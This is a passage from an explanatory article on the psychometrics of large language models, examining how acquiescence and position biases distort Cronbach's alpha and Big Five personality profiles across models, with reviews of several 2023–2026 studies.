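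As the keying becomes more balanced, alpha in the biased group falls from 0.96 to 0.26, while the trait's share of the score rises from 14% to 77%. A researcher who used alpha to choose among these six versions would therefore pick the worst one, and one who used it to decide which items to drop would start with the reverse-keyed ones.

A score can be 77% trait and have an alpha of only 0.26 because the formula for alpha treats the disagreement between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items as error that remains in the total. With five items of each kind, the biases cancel, so the total doesn't contain that error. Alpha is a lower bound on the reliability of a total score (Lee, 2026, *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*), and here it is far below the actual reliability. We can get a better figure by averaging each forward-keyed item with a reverse-keyed one, which cancels the bias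 within each pair. Alpha calculated from the five averages is 0.77.

A low alpha on a balanced instrument is good evidence that the items don't all measure one thing, but much weaker evidence that the total score does not reflect a trait at all.

### Why alpha can be negative

On a balanced instrument, more pairs of items are keyed in opposite directions than in the same direction, so c is negative and equals −1/(n − 1). The mean correlation falls below zero if the trait variance is smaller than the bias variance divided by n − 1. This threshold is one-ninth of the bias variance for ten items and one-third for four, so short balanced instruments produce negative alphas more easily.

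The formula for alpha also magnifies small negative correlations. If ten items have a mean correlation of −0.035, alpha is about −0.5. A negative alpha can't be a proportion of variance, and it isn't useful as a measure of how reliable the test is. It means that the items, scored as intended, tend slightly to vary in opposite directions.

Length, by contrast, raises alpha. Sixty items with the variances of the biased group would have an alpha of 0.86 even with perfectly balanced keying, though the mean correlation between items would be only 0.09. The mean correlation is therefore better for comparing instruments of different lengths, and Meyer and colleagues used it.

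The predicted relationship between the number of reverse-keyed items and the mean inter-item correlation is curved. In the biased group, the first reverse-keyed item lowers the mean correlation by 0.24, while the fifth lowers it by less than 0.03. A straight line still fits fairly well, since the two quantities have a correlation of −0.96 across the six rows of the table.

The coefficient is also −0.96 in the trait-driven group, where the mean correlation falls only from 0.35 to 0.29. A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so even a tiny bias would produce −0.96 if the instruments differed only in their keying.

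### The test across 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 29 instruments. Five are the personality scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory. The other 24 come from a risk-preference battery that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory, and include questionnaires about impulsiveness, sensation seeking and everyday risks, as well as choices between lotteries. For each instrument, the researchers calculated the mean inter-item correlation across the 56 models and, separately, across people.

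| | 56 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between keying proportion and mean inter-item correlation | −0.95 | −0.41 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.98 to −0.90 | −0.68 to −0.05 |

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' mean inter-item correlation averaged 0.61 and their alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. People were less consistent than the models on the first group of instruments and clearly more consistent on the balanced ones.

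The gap between −0.95 and −0.41 doesn't show how large the bias is, because a correlation coefficient doesn't measure the size of an effect. Instruments differ in many ways besides keying, such as how broad their topic is and how clear their items are. These differences account for most of the variation in consistency in people, but they hardly matter in models once we know the keying. The drop from 0.61 to about zero shows that the bias is large.

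We can use the two ends of that drop for a rough check. Suppose a ten-item instrument has a mean correlation of 0.61 when every item is forward-keyed and zero when half are reverse-keyed. Solving the equation for r̄ gives a bias variance nine times the trait variance, or a bias share of 90%. Meyer and colleagues used a different calculation and estimated the share at 81% to 90% on the personality scales. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the check assumes that trait and bias variances are the same for every instrument, which can't be strictly true.

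The human figure isn't zero either. Meyer and colleagues consider it consistent with the modest loss of validity that psychologists associate with reverse keying, but they think response bias in people should also be considered. If reverse-keyed items measure the trait less well, the models' figures could also fall a little, but not to zero or below, because items that measure a trait weakly still correlate positively after recoding. Only bias, or items that models read in the wrong direction, can make the correlations between opposite pairs negative.

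### Does the prompt create the pattern?

A pattern this regular might come from the way the researchers put the questions. In the main condition, each model saw one item per conversation and had to generate one of the permitted answers. Meyer and colleagues varied three features of this set-up on the open-weight models:

- whether the model could see the preceding items
- whether the researchers took the answer from the generated text or from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer
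- whether the answer options appeared in the usual order or the reverse order

Another version of the test included a real person's earlier answers in the model's conversation and measured the model's probabilities for the next answer. Across all ten conditions, the correlation between keying proportion and consistency ranged from −0.83 to −0.95, and no confidence interval extended above −0.67.

The measurement model explains why reversing the order of the options for every item makes so little difference. If a model prefers the last option, reversing the order changes its bias from agreement to disagreement, and the bias of a model that prefers the first option changes the other way. The biases still vary as much across models as before, and alpha depends only on that variance. The check therefore rules out one particular layout as the cause of the pattern, but it cannot distinguish a preference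 for agreeing from a preference for a position on the page.

The result isn't limited to small models. The researchers split the open-weight models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, at the median size of 7.5 billion, and the correlations for the two halves differed by at most 0.09 in every condition. They tested only ten proprietary models, and only in the main condition, so the most capable models were not tested in the prompting checks.

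### Confounds among the instruments

Keying was not randomly assigned to these instruments. Only 14 of the 29 contain enough forward- and reverse-keyed items for Meyer and colleagues to score the two kinds separately, and 12 of those belong to just three questionnaires: the personality inventory, an impulsiveness scale and a sensation-seeking scale. Six of the forward-keyed instruments are parts of a single questionnaire about risk-taking in different areas of life. Comparing balanced with unbalanced instruments therefore partly means comparing families of questionnaires that also differ in topic, length and answer format. The confidence interval from −0.98 to −0.90 treats the 29 instruments as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

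If the forward-keyed questionnaires simply covered more coherent topics, people should also have answered them far more consistently than the balanced ones, but the difference for people was modest. The two groups of questionnaires could still differ in a way that affects only models, for example if some answer formats are harder for models to use than for people. The cleanest test would be to write a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed version of every item in a single questionnaire, then vary the proportion of reverse-keyed items while keeping everything else the same.

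In Decisions from Description, the lottery task, keying coincides with gains and losses. If some models take more risks with gains and others with losses, their recoded answers to the two kinds of problem will correlate negatively, and alpha will be low or negative even without response bias. A low alpha on this task is therefore poor evidence of response bias, though one task out of 29 can't produce a correlation of −0.95.

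The comparison between humans and models is slightly uneven on the Lotteries task because people saw the options in random order, while the models always saw them in the same order. The task's keying proportion therefore differs between the two groups.

I would put more weight on the fall in consistency than on the exact coefficient.

The coefficient depends on which instruments the two batteries happened to include, but consistency near zero on the balanced instruments is hard to explain if the models differ mainly in the traits being measured.

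### Reliable scores from models playing roles

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used the same 300-item inventory in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* and reached a much more favourable conclusion. A later version of their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models and found that the larger ones trained to follow instructions gave reliable answers.

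Their design differed in one crucial respect. Each model answered the inventory 1,250 times, and each time the prompt told it to respond as a person with a certain short biography. One of these people liked to remodel homes, and another had Halloween as a favourite holiday. The researchers combined 50 biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five versions of the answer scale. They then calculated alpha separately for each model, with the 1,250 prompts as the respondents:

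| Model | Lowest and highest alpha across the five traits |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 |

Response bias can't have inflated these figures. Each trait has 60 items, of which 40% to 60% are reverse-keyed, so c is never more than about 0.02 and the bias adds almost nothing to the mean correlation. GPT-4o's alphas correspond to mean correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.35, which must come from something that varies with item content. Meyer and colleagues list this study among those whose reliability coefficients need re-evaluation in light of keying, but its inventory is nearly balanced, so the keying gives little reason to doubt them.

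Alpha depends on how respondents differ from one another. We can split a model's trait into a part that belongs to the model and a part that changes with the biography, and split its bias in the same way. When all 1,250 respondents are the same model, the parts that belong to the model are constant, so they add no variance and don't affect alpha. A model with a bias of +1 under every biography would get exactly the same alpha as an otherwise identical model with no bias. Alpha across personas therefore can't detect this constant bias, which distorts comparisons between models.

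The biographies add trait variance. Serapio-García and colleagues included them for this purpose, since a model that always gives the same answers has no variation to analyse. If a model's trait has a variance of 0.4 across biographies, its bias 0.05 and the noise 0.3, its alpha on a balanced ten-item instrument would be 0.92. The same model could belong to the biased group in the earlier table, where alpha on the same instrument is only 0.26, because that alpha is calculated across models rather than across biographies.

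A high alpha across personas therefore shows that a model can play different people consistently and that the questionnaire can distinguish those roles, but not that the questionnaire can distinguish one unprompted model from another. Similarly, an actor might answer consistently as 50 characters without revealing anything about the actor's own personality.

The personas also call for caution because the 1,250 respondents are 50 biographies repeated 25 times in different wordings, so they carry less information than 1,250 people would. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that this variation was not random enough for a proper analysis of which items group together. When they ran one anyway, more than 72% of the items grouped with the expected trait in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, and fewer than 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B.

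The traits also overlapped. GPT-4o's scores for a trait correlated 0.90 on average with its scores for the same trait on the shorter Big Five Inventory, but they also correlated 0.42 on average, ignoring sign, with its scores for the other traits. The items may correlate partly because of how likeable or fortunate the person in the biography seems. Balanced keying would not remove that influence, because it depends on what the items say.

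### One model, three alphas

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, show how much alpha depends on the personas. They used the model Qwen3-14B to simulate respondents to a survey about retirement. One scale measured how much people think about the future, with six items, four of them reverse-keyed. The model and the items stayed the same, and only the descriptions of the simulated people changed:

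| Description of each simulated person | Alpha | Mean inter-item correlation | Average variance of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and country | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Those three plus income, education, marital status and employment | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| The above plus hundreds of answers from a real survey | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.21 |

Garzón and colleagues were replicating a study whose human respondents had an alpha of 0.75. Their simulation came close, with an alpha of 0.71, when it used seven demographic facts. With three, alpha was only 0.24, because three facts were far too few to produce stable differences between the simulated people. A researcher could therefore report either alpha for the same model and scale.

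Alpha was highest with seven facts, but those answers weren't the most realistic. The simulated people's answers moved together within a narrow range, which Garzón and colleagues interpret as stereotyping. Adding the survey answers made the people more varied, but it also increased the variation specific to single items, which lowered alpha.

*Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* points out that even when psychologists move a test from one group of people to another, they usually have to adjust it carefully and check that it still works. Fifty biographies given to GPT-4o form one population and 56 models without biographies form another, so evidence that a test is reliable in one doesn't show that it is reliable in the other.

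Some studies also use "reliability" to mean that a model's result stays similar when the wording of the test changes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability when they varied the items and prompts. This is useful to know, but response bias can also persist when the wording changes. A model that agrees with everything will agree with a paraphrase, so only a statement with the opposite meaning will reveal the bias.

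### Bias or a recoding mistake?

A low alpha on a partly reverse-keyed instrument can also result from forgetting to recode the reverse-keyed answers. Lee made this mistake and documented the correction in an analysis of 889 datasets of human test answers, from a public collection that includes ability tests, clinical questionnaires and personality scales. After the correction, the median alpha was 0.84, and only 4% were below 0.50. Values near zero, like those of the models on balanced instruments, are therefore rare in human data.

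The original analysis had not scored all the items in the same direction. Correcting this changed 141 datasets, and in the 130 for which Lee could calculate alpha, the median rose from 0.398 to 0.820. On the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, where five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, a stricter reliability coefficient rose from a negative value to 0.89. Across the whole collection, that coefficient had been negative for 48 datasets, and the correction removed 27 of those negative values.

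So a missing recoding step can do to a set of good human data roughly what response bias does to the models' answers. The algebra offers a way to tell them apart. Without recoding, trait and bias swap places in the formula for the mean correlation, and the trait variance is the one that gets the weight c. For the two invented groups on a balanced ten-item instrument, this gives:

| | Alpha with recoding | Alpha without recoding |
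|---|---|---|
| Trait-driven group | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Biased group | 0.26 | 0.93 |

Correct recoding raises alpha if respondents differ mainly in trait and lowers it if they differ mainly in bias. A researcher with the raw answers can calculate alpha with and without recoding. If alpha is much higher without recoding, either the respondents are biased or the scoring key is wrong, and scoring human answers with the same key can show which. In the data that Meyer and colleagues analysed, people's answers to the balanced instruments remained consistent after recoding. A wrong key would have made those answers inconsistent, so it probably doesn't explain the models' results.

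Lee repaired the human datasets with an automatic rule that finds the main pattern of correlation among the items, reverses the items that correlate negatively with it, and keeps the change if the mean correlation rises by at least 0.03. On five human scales with published keys, the rule identified the right number of reverse-keyed items.

Applying the same rule to answers from biased models would do harm. In correctly recoded answers from the biased group, the main pattern is the bias, and half the items run against it. The rule would reverse those items, undoing the recoding. The mean correlation would rise from 0.03 to 0.59, so a researcher following the rule would keep the change and get an alpha of 0.93 for a score made almost entirely of bias. For language models, the direction of each item has to come from the published key or the meaning of the statement, not from the correlations.

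Some other reliability coefficients have a similar weakness. Lee found that coefficients from statistical models that estimate a separate weight for each item barely changed, in the median, when the recoding was corrected. Such a model can compensate for a recoding error by giving the reversed item a negative weight. On one ten-item extraversion scale with five reverse-keyed items, the model gave exactly five negative weights.

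In the persona study, Serapio-García and colleagues also tested PaLM 62B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Its alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, yet McDonald's omega, a coefficient based on how strongly items follow common factors, was about 1.00 for all five traits. Reporting only omega would have made the model look almost perfectly reliable. A response bias that shifted with the wording of the prompt could produce this combination. The raw answers to all 60 items would rise and fall together, and recoding the reverse-keyed half would make those items move opposite to the rest. For the base versions of Llama 2, alphas were mostly close to zero and omegas were below 0.5, as would be expected from mostly random answers.

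## How much of the difference between models is bias?

Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the systematic differences between language models on a Big Five inventory, depending on the trait. In people, the same calculation gives 9% to 16%. Each share is a ratio and applies only to the respondents it was calculated from, and both facts affect how much we can conclude from the models' figures.

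### The 56-model comparison

The researchers took 46 open-weight models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They tried to include nearly every text model there with 1 to 70 billion parameters that was trained to follow instructions. They added ten proprietary models: three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4, two of Qwen, one Gemini and one Grok. These ten answered the personality items on 15 April 2026 and the risk instruments on 27 May.

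The personality test was the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 60 items per trait, divided into six facets of ten items each. Meyer and colleagues took the human answers from an existing archive of 20,993 people and counted each model as one respondent. For every item, they started a new conversation and instructed the model to act as a respondent and reply only with one of the permitted answers. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer.

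| Range across the five traits | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward mean and raw reverse mean | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Bias share | 81% to 90% | 9% to 16% |

People who agree that they make friends easily tend to disagree that they prefer to be alone. Across models, however, higher agreement with extraverted statements goes with higher agreement with introverted ones. This held for all five traits, so the contrast doesn't depend on one badly written scale.

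Temperature zero may exaggerate the bias of some models. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 40%, "neutral" 35% and "disagree" 25% on every item, regardless of content. If its answers were sampled from these probabilities, they would average 3.15, a bias of only 0.15. At temperature zero it answers 4 every time, a bias of a full point. Meyer and colleagues reply that random sampling makes little difference in related work, and that a substantial change seems implausible given the size of their effects. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it by running the inventory both ways.

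### Constant answers, size and capability

Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item. Their forward and raw reverse means are identical, so they push the correlation toward +1, and a few such models can raise it substantially. If trait and bias each had a standard deviation of 0.35 points across the other 51 models, the bias share among those models would be 50%. Adding five models that answered all 1s or all 5s would raise it to about 81%, the bottom of the reported range.

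The five constant responders may well have raised the bias share, but the remaining models are also biased on average. Meyer and colleagues report the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, on an index that reaches 1 for a model that gives the same extreme answer throughout. On the personality scales the models averaged 0.30, or about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if all five constant responders scored 1, the other 51 models would still average 0.23, or nearly half a point.

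Among the open-weight models, bias was only weakly related to the number of parameters. Bias differed more clearly between open-weight and proprietary models. Across the 14 personality and risk instruments with enough forward- and reverse-keyed items, the bias index averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The least biased model in the panel scored 0.15 and the most biased 0.99.

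Meyer and colleagues compare these figures with a human value of 0.09, which makes even the best models look more biased than people. This is a bit unfair to the models because the human value is calculated from the mean answers of the whole sample, so people who lean toward agreeing cancel out people who lean toward disagreeing. Individual people must be more biased than 0.09 suggests, and no such averaging lowers the models' figures. Comparing a single model with individual people would require the distribution of bias among individuals.

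### How unusual is the bias by human standards?

Sühr and colleagues provided such a distribution in their 2023 study, published in conference proceedings in 2025. They compared three models with 1,015,342 human responses. Their agree bias is twice the bias b defined here.

GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 was higher than that of 89% of people, but the difference from people was not statistically significant. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both had an agree bias of 1.5, which was significantly different from people's. Fewer than one person in 200 has an agree bias that large. If human biases follow a bell curve centred on zero, these data imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 for b, and the typical person would be off by about 0.2 points in either direction. Meyer and colleagues' models were off by an average of 0.6 points on a different questionnaire.

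GPT-4's figure is less exact than it looks, because the index pools five traits. The index equals 2b for any single trait, but the published key of the 50-item questionnaire is uneven. For example, agreeing with eight of the ten neuroticism items raises the neuroticism score. A model with no bias that scores 2 for neuroticism and 4 for every other trait would have a pooled agree bias of −0.28, but the bias would be zero if the researcher scored the ten neuroticism items for emotional stability instead. An error of that size matters for a figure of 0.6 but hardly affects one of 1.5. Sühr and colleagues also coded GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's invalid replies as 3, the midpoint, which pulls the estimated bias toward zero.

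In their other experiment, Sühr and colleagues tested whether the Big Five appear in the models' answers at all. Each model completed the Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 characters, each described in a few short sentences such as "I am a vegan" and "I practice yoga daily". The researchers then looked for groups of items whose answers rose and fell together. In people, the items form five clear groups, one per trait, and answers to the reverse-keyed items in each group run opposite to answers to the forward-keyed ones. GPT-4 showed this opposition to a limited extent and the other two models hardly at all. None of the three produced the five clear groups.

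They also tested how well the expected structure fitted the answers. The comparative fit index below has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The model figures come from the version in which each model could see its earlier answers:

| | Each trait on its own | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
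| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

People's responses also miss the usual standard for fit, so comparing the models with people is more informative than comparing them with the standard. GPT-4 does about as well as people on single traits but worse when the five traits have to be distinguished from one another, though the human figure for that second comparison comes from a different questionnaire. Adding subscales and a factor for acquiescence made the fit roughly acceptable for people, but the software could not find a solution for the models with that factor included. This failure is hard to interpret with only 100 characters per model, and it isn't evidence that acquiescence is absent.

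The factor result, like alpha across personas, is about how one model varies across roles. It is therefore separate evidence from the bias share, which compares different models without roles.

### A ratio that rises when models are alike

The most serious objection to the headline figure is that bias can account for a large share of the differences between models even when the biases are modest, if the models have nearly the same traits.

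Studies suggest that models resemble one another. In *AI Psychometrics*, an early study that gave the Big Five Inventory to six English-language models, the profiles were "surprisingly homogeneous". *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, and attributes this to training that favours safe and helpful answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, the agreeableness scores of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were within 0.03 points of one another, while the standard deviation among people was 0.72. We should expect some resemblance because all three models come from one company, but they differ far less than people do.

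We can get a rough idea of how much this matters by combining the published figures. On the personality scales the models' biases averaged 0.6 points in size, and they fell on both sides of zero, so their standard deviation was probably at least 0.6. A bias share of 85% then implies a trait standard deviation of about 0.25. For people, 0.7 is a fair value for the trait, since the human standard deviations in the study of the three OpenAI models ran from 0.66 to 0.90. A bias share of 12% then implies a standard deviation of 0.26 for bias, close to the 0.24 implied by Sühr and colleagues' data. With these four numbers we can swap one ingredient at a time:

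| | Trait SD | Bias SD | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.26 | 12% |
| Models | 0.25 | 0.60 | 85% |
| Models' bias with people's trait differences | 0.70 | 0.60 | 42% |
| People's bias with models' trait differences | 0.25 | 0.26 | 52% |

If models differed in trait as much as people do, the same biases would account for less than half of the systematic variance. If models were no more biased than people, bias would still account for about 52%, because models differ so little in trait. The gap between 12% and 85% therefore seems to have two causes of similar importance: models are about twice as biased as people, and they differ less in trait.

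The exact numbers are rough, since they mix several questionnaires and the human standard deviations include some noise, but the objection holds even if the errors are fairly large. The claim that differences between models mostly reflect bias describes this panel well. The bias share can't show that the models' answers themselves mostly reflect bias, because a trait level that all the models share adds nothing to the variance between them, however strongly it shapes every answer.

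Meyer and colleagues state their main finding as a claim about differences between models, which the data support. In their abstract, they go further and call the profiles artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". But a profile can be useless for telling two models apart and still correctly show that both are agreeable.

### Agreeable chatbots in a panel that clusters at the midpoint

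In the 56-model panel, trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale, but many other studies find chatbots highly agreeable and conscientious. If the panel is right, those studies may have measured a tendency to agree with test items rather than these traits.

Response bias can't explain some models' high scores. *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbots with different personalities, gave the Mini-IPIP to several models 30 times each. This questionnaire measures agreeableness with two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items. ChatGPT-4o scored 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, so in all 30 runs it must have strongly agreed with both forward-keyed items and strongly disagreed with both reverse-keyed ones. The estimators therefore give a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 4.64 on the same scale. ChatGPT-4o's near-maximum score for open-mindedness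 on the Big Five Inventory-2, another balanced instrument, also suggests a high trait level rather than response bias.

Four items are very few, and all of them concern sympathy for and interest in other people, which developers train assistants to show. The 60 agreeableness items of the IPIP-NEO-300 also cover modesty, trust and moral conduct. A model at the ceiling on sympathy but near the middle on trust would score lower on this longer, broader scale without the two results contradicting each other.

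The bigger difference is probably in the models tested. Studies that find agreeable chatbots mostly test well-known commercial products. Such products make up 10 of the 56 respondents here, and half of the open-weight models have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. If the ten proprietary models had an average agreeableness of 4.5 and the 46 open-weight models 3.2, the panel would average 3.4. A model that barely responds to the content of the items gets a trait estimate near 3 however it behaves in conversation, as the five constant responders do. We should expect scores to cluster at the midpoint when many models in the panel handle the questionnaire badly.

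If this explanation is right, more capable models should have trait estimates further from the midpoint, always toward the socially approved end. If they do, a good part of the remaining 10% to 19% of the variance would reflect how reliably a model gives the approved answer. This analysis counts socially desirable responding as trait, so the trait share is an upper limit on how much of the variation is personality in the usual sense.

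### Which models count as respondents?

A bias share always describes a population. For people that population is fairly clear, even if visitors to a personality website are not typical of humanity, but for models it depends on which ones the researchers include. Meyer and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model that almost nobody uses the same weight as GPT-5.4. This is defensible for asking how models in general differ, but most readers of model profiles want to know, for example, whether Claude is more cautious than Gemini, and the 85% doesn't apply to that comparison. Meyer and colleagues say that ten proprietary models are too few for standard statistical tests, though the ten include most of those available at the time.

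The 56 respondents are also not independent. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B count as two, on the grounds that they are separately trained systems, although they share a developer, much of their training data and a training recipe. Siblings carry less information than strangers. Here is how much that could matter for the trait with the lowest correlation, +0.61, under three assumptions about how many independent models the panel is really worth:

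| Independent models | 95% interval for the correlation | Corresponding bias share |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | +0.41 to +0.75 | 71% to 88% |
| 20 | +0.23 to +0.83 | 61% to 91% |
| 10 | −0.03 to +0.90 | 48% to 95% |

Even in the worst row, the interval stays far above 16%, the highest value for people, so family resemblance can't explain the contrast with humans. It does mean we shouldn't read much into the difference between 81% for one trait and 90% for another.

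One way to check for this problem is to drop a family of models and see what changes. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this for a questionnaire about chatbot behaviour, refitting the structure of the answers 17 times and leaving out a different developer each time. The structure changed little in most refits. But removing OpenAI's four models, out of 25, changed how the items about verbosity grouped. Their match with the original grouping fell to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match.

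Meyer and colleagues list further limits. They tested only models trained as assistants, so their results don't cover base models. They tested each model only in its default state, without an assigned character, because they consider this most relevant to how people use a deployed model. They also covered only two domains, personality and risk. Results could differ in other domains, since the bias index differed even between these two, averaging 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality scales.

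### Do the results hold for more capable models?

Contreras's study is also the best available check on whether the bias share is lower among leading models. Its 25 models, from 17 developers, were nearly all large or recent, and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered every item 30 times in March 2026, at a temperature of 1, and its score for an item was the average of those answers. The study included the 44-item Big Five Inventory for comparison.

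Contreras didn't calculate bias shares, but the reported alphas put limits on them. On a nearly balanced scale, a clearly positive mean correlation has to come from the trait. For neuroticism, for instance, the alpha of 0.80 corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.33. Under the measurement model, at least a third of the variance in a typical item must then be trait, and the bias share can't exceed 63% even if the answers contain no noise at all. The same reasoning gives:

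| Trait | Reverse-keyed items | Alpha across 25 models | Highest possible bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 3 of 8 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Conscientiousness | 4 of 9 | 0.72 | 70% |
| Agreeableness | 4 of 9 | 0.63 | 76% |

All three limits are below 81%, the lowest figure in the 56-model panel, as we would expect if stronger models follow the content of the items more closely. But with 25 models, the alphas are imprecise. The true alpha for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and at 0.4 the limit would rise to 84%.

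The results for extraversion were very different. The five forward-keyed items had an alpha of 0.93, but all eight items together had an alpha of 0.17. Putting both numbers into the measurement model gives a bias share of about 90%, as high as any in the 56-model panel. The forward mean was 3.89 and the recoded reverse mean was 3.26, so the average model had a bias of about +0.3. Contreras sampled each answer 30 times, so temperature zero can't explain this result. The three reverse-keyed items may still measure something separate. A chatbot might sensibly describe itself as both enthusiastic and reserved, in which case the two kinds of item would fail to oppose each other even without response bias.

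Only two of the ten items on the openness scale are reverse-keyed, and the scale's alpha of 0.78 is compatible with bias making up any share of the difference between models, up to 100%.

The main part of Contreras's study suggests substantial bias among these models. Contreras wrote 240 statements about how chatbots behave, about half of them reverse-keyed, and used the answers to group them. This produced five groups containing 100 of the statements. Agreeing with any statement raises the score in three of the groups and lowers it in the other two. A model gets a high score for "responsiveness", for example, by disagreeing that it treats instructions as "a starting point" and also by disagreeing that it follows a user's suboptimal approach without comment, although these habits are nearly opposite. Since a general readiness to disagree earns a high score on this 29-item scale, differences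 in that readiness may well be what the scale measures.

The correlations between the groups also fit this reading. Agreement raises the scores for boldness and guardedness, while disagreement raises the scores for responsiveness and deference. Responsiveness correlated −0.63 with boldness, and deference correlated −0.64 with guardedness. Responsiveness and deference correlated +0.43 with each other. The remaining correlations were weak, so one general tendency can't be the whole explanation.

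Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have inflated the consistency of the scales, but notes that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements within a group differed by at most 0.22 points. However, these differences are averages over all the models, so they can be small even when the bias share is large. For example, if one model has a bias of +1 toward agreeing and another has a bias of −1 toward disagreeing, their average is zero.

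Evidence on newer releases is thinner. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested yes-or-no logic questions and found that current models, including ones trained to reason step by step, still had extreme biases toward one answer. These questions have correct answers, and a model may fall back on the answer it usually gives when it can't work out the logic, so it might not show the same bias when describing itself. But the result makes it unlikely that response bias has disappeared in the latest generation.

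*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* gave 22 models, including DeepSeek-V4, whole Russian-language questionnaires in a single prompt. Nearly all scored high in neuroticism, the reverse of the usual finding. The models might have expressed more worry in Russian, or they might have agreed more with statements of any kind. The study measured normalised scale scores and how much they varied between runs, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately would be an easy way to find out, since the researchers have released 9,642 records of the models' test results.

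## What kind of bias do models show, and what causes it?

An estimated bias of +0.5 means that a model's answers are half a point too close to "strongly agree", whatever the statement. The estimate doesn't identify the cause, because on a typical questionnaire "strongly agree" is also the highest number and the last option. A model that tends to agree, one that tends to choose high numbers and one that tends to choose the last option will therefore all give the same answers.

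A forward-reverse comparison sorts habits by whether they push the raw answers to both kinds of item in the same direction. For a socially approved trait such as agreeableness, this gives:

| Habit | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items, raw | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with statements | Up | Up | Bias |
| Preferring high numbers | Up | Up | Bias |
| Preferring the last option, or label B, where that option scores high | Up | Up | Bias |
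| Answering "no" | Down | Down | Bias |
| Giving the socially approved answer | Up | Down | Trait |

The last row has an exception when two opposite items both sound flattering, such as "I plan ahead" and "I am spontaneous". A model that gives socially approved answers will agree with both, and the estimators will count that as bias.

Changing the format can separate biases that look alike. Suppose the scale is reversed, so that 1 stands for "strongly agree" and 5 for "strongly disagree". A model that tends to agree now answers 1, while one that tends to pick high numbers still answers 5 and seems to disagree with everything. Printing the options in a different order, with each option keeping its number, tests whether the model favours a position. Labels need a separate test, because Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that relabelling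 the options can change a model's answers.

### Position, word and verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several of these biases in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. Each dilemma appeared both as "do you approve?" and as "do you oppose?", so a model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang measured the preference for "yes" on a scale from −1 to +1, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two measurements gives the preference for the word, because that preference affects both in the same way. Half the difference gives the preference for a position, which affects them in opposite ways.

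Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Of this, −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 was a preference for the second option. Both Gemini models favored the first option, but the direction could change when Huang used other labels.

A second design used neutral labels such as A and B for the affirmative and negative answers. It revealed a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, which is probably the closest match to human acquiescence. The preference was largest in GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off, at +0.42, although the same model's pull in ordinary yes/no questions was only −0.08. Huang treats the ordinary questions as hiding the preference, which would require an almost equal pull toward the word "no" to cancel it. The preference might instead be weaker in yes/no questions.

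A model's pull also depends on how settled its view is. Huang describes the chance of choosing a course of action as

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

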